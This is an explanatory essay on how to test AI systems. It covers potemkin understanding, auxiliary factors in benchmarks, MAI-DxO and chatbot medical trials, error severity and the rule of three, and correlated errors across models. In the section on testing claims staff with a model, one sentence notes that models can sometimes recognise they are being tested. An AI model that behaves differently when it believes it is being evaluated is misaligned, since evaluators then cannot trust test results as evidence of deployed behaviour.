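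Take the haiku, a poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people understand the word in only three ways. Some have it right, some think the middle line has 8 syllables, and some think any three-line poem will do. An examiner shows them a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and asks whether it is a haiku. People with either misconception say yes, so anyone who says no must have it right. The examiner can now predict how that person will judge any other poem. (Real exams ask more questions, partly to catch lucky guesses.)

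An interpretation *f* gives each text a 1 if it counts as a haiku and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and H is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if *f\** is the only interpretation in H that agrees with *f\** on every question in S, and removing any question from S would make this false.

The guarantee covers only interpretations in H. A language model might accept 5-7-5 poems as haikus unless they mention a city, a rule no person uses. The model would reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass the exam, then get every haiku that mentions Paris wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A model has it when its interpretation agrees with *f\** on all of S but differs elsewhere.

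"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things as people do. Its formal result is weaker, showing that the exams are valid if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations, but not that they are invalid otherwise. An exam could still work for a system whose misunderstandings were unlike any person's, as long as each one led to a wrong answer somewhere in the exam. Examiners therefore need to know how models go wrong and write questions that expose those errors. A list of such errors is never complete, and a new model may need a new list.

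A good exam score has some value however the system works, because a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same exam. The score is weaker evidence of how the model would do in a job, since few jobs consist of answering exam questions.

### Correct definitions, wrong uses

To measure how common potemkin understanding is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each model first had to define a concept, since people who can define a haiku clearly can usually recognise one. It then had to use the concept by classifying examples, generating new ones, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit.

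The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that pure guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong. The other two figures are plain error rates, so the models made mistakes more often when generating and editing than when classifying.

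In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyming scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

One objection is that people also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues grant that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it, so they tried a stricter keystone that required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that met it did only modestly better on ten further questions, so making an exam longer may not help much.

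The study gives weaker evidence about how people would have done, because it reports no scores for a human comparison group. The researchers judged from examples that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Some of the material was also open to dispute. Experts labelled the psychological biases in posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a model that disagreed with a label may still have understood the concept.

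The researchers also tested whether models were consistent with themselves. Each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in only 2%, yet DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the editing tasks. A self-check, like asking a question several times, misses the errors that a model makes consistently.

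These rates were measured on models that developers have since replaced, so a buyer can't infer from them how often a current model fails. The buyer can find out by repeating the test on the system it is considering, using concepts that matter in its own work.

### Failing a system that could do the work

A test can also make a system look less able than it is. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a system which fails a test must lack the ability in question. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary factor, something that lowers performance without being part of the ability. For example, a student who gets a sum wrong in her head may get it right with pen and paper.

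One such factor is an extra demand in the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank on whether models follow the rules of grammar. One method is to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence. Another is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

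Unequal instructions can have a similar effect. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

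A system may also fail a test because it can't do enough computation before answering. Many models solve problems when they write out intermediate steps but fail the same problems when they have to answer at once. In one experiment, a model read about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". After a few rounds of internal processing, the model favoured "jars" as the missing word. After more rounds, it correctly favoured "glow sticks".

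Evaluators risk explaining away every failure like this. When models did badly at letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles required counting, which models do poorly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf would settle such disputes by asking whether the failure came from the parts of the system that normally produce its successes. Most organisations can't look inside a model to find out, but they can remove the suspected obstacle and repeat the test. If the model still fails with the programming tool, counting doesn't fully explain the failure.

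An organisation also has to decide whether a test's demand is auxiliary to the job or part of it. Hu and Frank's probabilities are good evidence for a publisher that wants a model to write grammatical prose, but a publisher that wants it to mark other people's grammar needs the explicit judgements, and competence that appears only in the probabilities is of no use to it. A test that allows an hour of computing per question is also misleading if the organisation will pay for only a minute.

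### What a score is evidence of

Potemkin understanding and auxiliary factors both weaken construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half included any evidence of construct validity.

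The reviewers give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles the larger numbers in, say, a company's accounts.

The words people use for abilities can lead them to assume that models are like humans. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that people who hear that a model can "reason" will also expect related strengths, such as a good memory. These abilities tend to go together in people, and psychologists have mapped how. Freiesleben recommends that researchers draw up a similar map for models, called a "nomological network", before they write a test of reasoning, starting from the human map and correcting it where models differ.

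In another school of thought, which Freiesleben associates with the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, the only question is whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. He objects that this gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning is. This is a fair objection to a general theory of machine abilities, but a narrower approach may suit an institution quite well, since the institution can decide whether a system is good enough at sorting insurance claims without first settling what reasoning is.

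Attitude questionnaires written for people can fail to predict how a model behaves. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then had them write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to people moving house and give advice on moral dilemmas. The scores didn't match the behaviour. On sexism and racism, models with worse scores tended, if anything, to show less bias in these tasks. Most answers had stayed the same when the researchers reworded the questions slightly, so a questionnaire can give stable scores that don't predict behaviour.

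### A test for one job

Suppose an insurer wants a language model to sort water damage claims. The insurer's policies cover sudden leaks but not slow seepage. The model can pass the insurer's exam for new claims staff, and managers want to know whether that is enough.

An insurer should first define the model's job, which is to read customers' letters, some of them confused or incomplete, and mark each claim as covered, not covered or unclear. The test cases should be a random sample of past claims, with extra cases of any kind that is important but rare. Using private files also avoids a problem with published exam questions, which may have been in the model's training data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists this contamination among the reasons why benchmark scores can be unrealistically high.

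Next, the insurer should vary the cases. Human exams rarely repeat a question in different wordings, but a model's answer may change with the wording or with the names in a problem. Testers can rewrite each letter, change the customer's name or add a remark about a holiday, none of which should alter the decision. They should also change facts that should alter it, such as whether the pipe burst overnight or dripped for six months.

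The model should also have to use the policy's terms, not just explain them. After defining "sudden" correctly, it might sort a set of claims, invent one that falls just outside the policy, and say which detail would bring it inside. These are Mancoridis and colleagues' three tasks applied to insurance. Claims staff should attempt them too, since the lack of a human comparison weakened the original study.

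For that comparison, the staff and the model need the same conditions. Both should see the same files, and if new staff receive a handbook and ten worked examples, the model should get them too. *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing incidental demands separately. For instance, if the model has to enter its decisions in a rigid form, testers should check whether it can fill in the form before they blame its judgement. The insurer can then run a second comparison under working conditions, where staff can telephone the customer and the model has whatever tools and computing time the budget allows. The first comparison is better evidence of competence, while the second is closer to the performance the insurer will get in practice.

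Finally, the test should include claims staff using the model. They may leave out facts when they question it or ignore its good answers, and testing the model alone won't reveal this. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### A diagnostic system against physicians

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a useful case because its developers avoided the usual exam format. Many medical AI systems receive all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how MAI-DxO instead selects questions about the patient's history and tests to order, then uses the results to select further tests. A program called an orchestrator coordinates these steps through a simulated panel of clinical experts.

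EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results from a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The results cover two sets of simulated cases, one of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and one of more typical emergency department cases.

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
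| Complex cases, physicians without them | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

In the table, MAI-DxO was nearly four times as accurate as physicians without references, but only 2.3 times as accurate as those who could look things up. The second comparison is fairer, because doctors look things up at work and language models have learned from a great deal of written material.

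The comparison with physicians may still be too favourable to the system. The study tested generalists working alone and left out the specialists and teams to whom a hospital would normally refer such baffling cases. The 36% is therefore of little use to a hospital considering MAI-DxO in place of its specialists. It is more useful to a rural clinic whose only doctor is a generalist, though the clinic's patients probably look more like the emergency cases, where the system led by 33 percentage points instead of 47.

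The study is good evidence that the system can find the expected diagnosis by asking for information step by step, which is closer to medical work than a multiple-choice exam. It doesn't show that patients would do better, because the simulation didn't measure their outcomes and the right diagnosis is only part of treatment. Published case reports describe people who turned out to be ill, so accuracy on them doesn't show how often the system would order needless tests for healthy people. A cheaper version scored 81% on the complex cases at less than half the estimated benchmark cost of comparison systems, but nobody has yet observed such savings in a hospital.

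The 83% is a score for the orchestrator and its underlying model together. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the orchestrator, at an estimated $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO scored 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. Much of the accuracy came from the model, and the orchestrator's clearest contribution was reducing the cost. A hospital that buys the same orchestrator with a different model would need to test it again.

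Microsoft announced the *Science* results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Wording of this kind worries Freiesleben, since a reader could easily take it to cover treatment, bedside judgement and everything else a brilliant doctor does.

### Chatbots and their users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people consult a model. They wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions a person should consider.

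The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
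|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, a little under half of the others would have.

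Some of the models' knowledge was lost at two points in the conversations. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Users had often left out something important. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The larger loss came afterwards, because about half of the relevant conditions that came up did not appear in users' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

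The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. In the second, a language model played the patient in place of the human participants. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how hard real people found it. An organisation that tests a chatbot on simulated customers to save money may therefore fix the wrong problems.

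Some of the gap between models and users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists several possibilities has more chances to match the list. The scoring rule can't explain why chatbot users did worse than people without a chatbot, though, because it applied to both groups.

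The participants weren't actually ill, and real fear might make people describe their symptoms more carefully or less so. The data are from late 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users will benefit. The result is strong evidence that high scores for a model tested alone don't guarantee good results for its users, though it doesn't show how well today's chatbots perform. An organisation planning a public service would need to run its own trial.

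MAI-DxO may avoid part of the problem, because it selects the questions to ask instead of relying on patients to know which symptoms matter. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study should show whether the system can get the necessary facts from real patients. The researchers would also have to track what patients do afterwards to learn whether they act on good advice.

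## Measuring how often, how badly and how predictably a system fails

When an organisation tests a system on its own work, the share of cases the system gets right does not show how serious the failures are, which cases they fall on, or whether other systems fail on the same cases. An error profile records all of this. An organisation can hardly decide whether to rely on a system without an error profile, though even a good profile may not be enough to justify relying on it.

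### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose the insurer from the previous section runs its model on 2,000 past water damage claims, picked at random, and senior staff check every decision. They sort the claims by type and count refusing a large valid claim as a severe error. They also run another company's model on the same claims. These invented figures show what they might find.

| Type of claim | Claims | Errors | Severe errors | Errors the other model also made |
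|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 1,400 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Leaking appliance | 500 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Leak that began at an unknown time | 100 | 26 | 2 | 19 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 50 | 2 | 28 |

The model is 97.5% accurate overall, but 5% of the claims account for more than half its errors, including both severe ones. If staff handle those claims themselves, the model's error rate falls from 2.5% to about 1.3%.

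*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises average accuracy as a measure of AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by editing code or managing a database. Average accuracy counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as equal failures. It also does not show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails at random.

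To measure that difference, they run each task several times, find the share *p* of runs that succeed, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks to get the agent's consistency. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can score very differently. If one always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20, its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds on any given task in 80% of runs, its consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. Users can learn which 20 tasks not to give the first agent. They can't do this with the second, but they can catch many of its errors by running each task twice and comparing the results.

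Consistency is one of twelve measures in the study, which covered 15 models released over 24 months. Accuracy rose over that time, but overall reliability improved only a little.

### What the errors cost

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that making fewer errors does not by itself make an AI's answer better justified than a doctor's, because a count of errors leaves out what the errors are like. In their example, an oncologist gets 950 of every 1,000 judgements right and a medical AI gets 990 right. The oncologist thinks a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and the AI's output is that she isn't. If only the number of errors mattered, the AI's answer would be the better justified.

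Assigning invented amounts of harm to the errors in their figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of the oncologist's 50 errors does 1 unit of harm. Nine of the AI's ten errors also do 1 unit each, but the tenth is severe. The AI makes a fifth as many errors, but it does more harm in total if the severe error does more than 41 units. If an ordinary error means a short delay in treatment and the severe one means a death, most people would put the harm of the severe error far above 41 units.

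The example assumes that the oncologist never makes a severe error. If she also makes one in every 1,000 judgements, her total is 49 + *c*, and the AI is better however large *c* is. The comparison therefore depends on the difference between the AI's rate of severe errors and the staff's, which an organisation can't know unless it scores its staff's errors too.

The break-even cost also depends on how many of the AI's ten errors are severe. If *k* are severe, it is 1 + 40/*k*, which is 21 for two severe errors and 9 for five. One severe error in 1,000 cases is weak evidence about the true rate of severe errors. Even if that rate were nearly five per 1,000, a sample of that size would contain at most one severe error about 5% of the time.

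Someone has to decide how much weight each failure gets, and a convenient scale can hide the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, multiply the average weight by how often violations occur, and subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. An agent that commits mild violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits disastrous violations in 1%. The researchers recognise that averages can obscure rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint.

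*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Average severity calculated from a few dozen failures is therefore unreliable, because the failure that would dominate the average may not have happened yet.

An organisation should score an error by the harm it would do after the usual checks, because a strange error isn't necessarily a severe one. If an image program labels a photograph of a cube as a hippopotamus, anyone who looks at the photograph will notice. In Rathkopf and Heinrichs's medical example, an AI diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis, a mistake that could do great harm before anyone realises.

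### Where the errors fall

The two spans of Gans's bridge, from the first section, are 2 and 8 metres long. Their average length is 5 metres, but averaged over the distance a person walks, the span underfoot is 6.8 metres long. The mathematical model that the bridge illustrates gives a rule for when to use a system whose weak spots are unknown.

In the model, tasks lie along a line and nearby tasks tend to have similar answers. The correct answer drifts at random along the line as Brownian motion, with the variance of the difference between two answers equal to the distance between the tasks. The system has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them by drawing a straight line from each point to the next. In a gap of length *X*, at distance *d* from one end, its expected squared error is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. This is zero at both ends, *X*/4 in the middle and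 *X*/6 on average.

A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The average gap that users meet is therefore the average of *X*² divided by the average of *X*, which for the bridge is 34/5, or 6.8. If the known points are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average that users meet is 2/λ. Users' average error is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ).

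Gans sets the value of using the system on a task at 1 minus the ratio of the expected squared error to *q*, and the value of doing without it at 0. Here *q* is the amount of error the user can tolerate, which is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who can't tell which tasks are risky should adopt the system only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). A manager who relies on a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight will put the average error at 1/(6λ) and adopt the system at half the proper tolerance. If *q* is between the two thresholds, the staff would be better off without the system.

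Scaling up a system, for example with more training data, corresponds to a higher λ. If λ doubles, the average error halves, and more organisations should adopt the system. But the new knowledge is also placed at random, so the average gap users meet is still twice the average gap, and the system stays as uneven as before. A developer can do better by targeting the longest gaps. On the bridge, a new support in the middle of an 8-metre span reduces the average error users meet 16 times as much as one in the middle of a 2-metre span. Both supports would raise the score equally on a benchmark with one question per span.

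The same formula shows how much a user gains from seeing the supports. Suppose each point on the bridge is a task and *q* is 1, which means tolerating an average span of 6 metres. A user who can't see the supports has an average error of 6.8/6, or 1.13, so using the system is worth −0.13 per task. A user who can see them, and uses the system only on the short spans, gains 0.67 on a fifth of the tasks, or 0.13 per task overall. The system is also safe enough within 1.17 metres of each end of a long span, and using it there too raises the gain to about 0.24 per task.

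Users usually have to find out by trial and error which tasks a system does reliably. Gans shows that they can learn this quickly if the work is narrow and standardised, but only slowly if it is open-ended. If they avoid all the tasks they think are unsafe, they may never discover that a new version can do some of them.

### Testing the assumptions

Gans's model is theoretical, and he doesn't estimate λ or *q* for any real system. Its most doubtful assumption is probably that tasks are spread evenly, which the first section questioned. If 80% of an office's tasks fell on the short spans, its average span would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, which is better than the engineer's 5. This could well happen, because people have usually written about the subjects they often ask about, and a model learns from that writing. Benchmarks may then make a system look worse than it is for ordinary work.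 An organisation can avoid assuming how its tasks are spread by testing a random sample of them, as the insurer did, since the sample will contain easy and hard cases in about the same proportions as its work.

The model also assumes that all errors result from distance from something the system knows, but some errors don't fit that description. The language models in the study of potemkin understanding defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them, and GPT-J's tendency to miss a sum by exactly ten seems to come from how it reads off the answer. More knowledge of nearby cases might not fix either fault.

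Gans's other assumptions matter less. Real tasks differ in many dimensions rather than one, but he shows that users still meet large gaps disproportionately often in higher dimensions, although the exact formulas change. To study how slowly users discover improvements, he also assumes that a larger system is never worse than its predecessor at any task. An organisation can't count on this when a supplier replaces a model, so it should retest the tasks it had considered safe.

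Finally, the basic model assumes that doubling the size of an error doubles the harm. Gans relaxes this assumption by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the expected error. Users with a lot to lose may then do best with the system whose error is more uniform, even if its average error is higher. This agrees with the oncology example, where one severe error can outweigh forty ordinary ones.

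### Failures that have not happened yet

The insurer's model made no severe errors on 1,900 claims about burst pipes and leaking appliances. This suggests that severe errors on such claims are rare, though it doesn't rule them out.

If the true failure rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce no failures at least one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

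For the insurer, 3/1,900 is about 0.16%. If its system handles 100,000 such claims a year, it could still make nearly 160 severe errors a year despite its clean record. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 claims without a severe error. In the oncology example, even 1,000 judgements without a severe error would be compatible with a rate as high as three per 1,000, and at that rate the break-even cost falls from 41 to about 14.

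Testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that some industries require. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If each hour counts as a case, one aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years without a catastrophe to establish that rate under the rule of three. Aviation regulators also set design requirements. For example, flight-critical software must behave the same way every time.

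The rule assumes that the cases are independent. If 600 of the insurer's claims came from one storm and were written up by the same loss adjuster, they amount to far fewer than 600 independent tests. The rule also applies only to cases like those in the sample. For example, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 52 models 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong, which put the rate of such questions below about 3%. Chen then used 79 questions from the same set without the answer options, and found ten (12.7%) that every model tested got wrong. When there are options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly.

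Strange errors can make the rule unreliable in another way. Suppose the insurer's model refuses any claim whose letter contains a certain reference code, which has nothing to do with the damage and appears in one letter in 10,000. A random sample of 1,900 letters has an 83% chance of missing the code. The bound of 0.16% is still correct, because the fault affects only 0.01% of letters. But if the insurer redesigns its website and the new form prints the code on every letter, the model will refuse every claim. Testers are unlikely to have tried the code on purpose, since they had no reason to think it mattered.

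Rathkopf and Heinrichs discuss a possible safeguard from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, accepting only systems whose answers never differ from the truth by more than a set distance. Experts' judgements of similarity would define the distance. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite number of tests can establish "never", and that the rule would probably exclude some systems that are strange but more accurate than the alternatives. A more modest precaution is to keep sampling after the system is in use, and to start the count again whenever the model or the form of its inputs changes.

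### Copies of one model

Everything so far concerns one system working alone. If many organisations use the same model, or one organisation uses it everywhere, its errors can occur in many places at once.

Suppose 100 clinics each see a patient with the same symptoms. If each clinic has its own doctor, who is wrong about 1% of cases independently of the others, each case leads to one error on average. More than four clinics are wrong about the same case only once in 300 cases, and all 100 are practically never wrong together. Now suppose all the clinics use one model, which is also wrong about 1% of cases and always gives the same answer to the same case. The average is still one error per case, but all 100 clinics are wrong together in 1% of cases and none are wrong in the rest.

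Second opinions from copies of the same model also lose their value. If each doctor and each copy is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of three independent doctors is wrong about 0.03% of the time, while a majority of three copies is still wrong 1% of the time because they all make the same errors.

Doctors' errors are partly shared, because they learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases hard. A language model doesn't always repeat its errors, because it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much this variation helps when small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together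 perfectly.

Under a standard formula, *n* answers with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. With these correlations, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.65.

### Do different models fail on different cases?

An organisation can try to avoid shared errors by having a different company's model check the first. How much this helps depends on how far the two models' errors overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the chance that both are wrong as *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

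Two models with independent errors and error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong 0.5% of the time. At worst, the better model would be wrong only when the other was, and both would be wrong 5% of the time. A correlation of only 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%, five times the rate under independence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the studies on how much real models' errors overlap, examined more than 350 models. One set of multiple-choice results covered 71 models and questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their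 companies and designs differed. An organisation that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence between their errors than it expects.

Random choice is a weak baseline, since people also tend to pick the same plausible wrong answers. The study had no human comparison group, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a rough comparison. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. On this and two similar tasks, the models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes, while Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

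All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Even so, unanimity among models is much weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it appears to be.

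A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

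Chen explains why adding more models may soon stop helping. Suppose no model can solve a fraction π of problems, and each model fails independently on the rest with probability *a*. The chance that all *m* models fail is then π + (1 − π)*a*ᵐ. If π is 5% and *a* is 10%, two models both fail on about 6% of problems, and adding more models cannot bring this below 5%. In practice, Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The true figure is uncertain because 17 is a small number and mistakes in the answer key would look the same as shared failures. But estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so an organisation that wants to know how often all its models fail together has to count those cases directly.

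An organisation can still gain something by choosing its models carefully. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. When the groups answered by majority vote, the diverse ones gave between 0.2 and 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction came on a very hard test, where the diverse groups also left more questions unanswered and got slightly fewer right. This trade-off may be worthwhile for an organisation that can pass unanswered cases to its staff.

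Buying systems from different developers is a cruder way to get diversity. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to infer from the internal values of 15 models whether each treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

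The insurer can count shared errors on past claims because its staff know the right decisions. In the table, the other model repeated 28 of the 50 errors, so a policy of checking only the claims on which the two models disagree would miss more than half of them. (Whether staff would miss the same ones is a separate question.)

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to detect errors that two models share on new claims, where nobody yet knows the right answer. Each model judges a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because the statements can't both be true. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the material. It can't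 catch the rest, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

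## Choosing the grounds for trust: track record, explanation or a checkable result

An error profile describes a system's mistakes without explaining how the system works. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to justify trust. Some hold that a good record, carefully gathered, justifies relying on a system nobody understands. Others think a few very odd mistakes can undermine even an excellent record. In some fields, people can avoid much of this dispute by checking each answer, regardless of what produced it.

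### The case for relying on results

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments it could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Good evidence that the drugs helped was enough to justify using them. London thought medical AI should be held to the same standard, with careful tests of its accuracy on the task taking priority over explanations.

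He also warned that a convincing explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, for example, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning was plausible, but a large trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

AI systems can fail in ways nobody expects, as medicines can. Thalidomide, which doctors gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe defects in thousands of babies. Governments responded mainly by demanding more testing and by tracking side effects, without requiring manufacturers to explain how every drug works. The comparison is weaker in another respect. A pill's composition stays the same, but a supplier can replace a model overnight, and the old test results may not apply to the new one.

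Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, two philosophers of computing, developed a theory to support this position in 2018, which they called computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say why the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek applied this view to computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma later extended the theory to medical AI.

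Their evidence of reliability includes more than a count of right answers. It also covers tests of the program against known results, checks that its output survives small changes in the assumptions, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert judgement. Expert judgement is probably the weakest of these when a system works in a non-human way, because experts' sense of which answers look plausible comes from their own methods.

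### Roger and the hippopotamus

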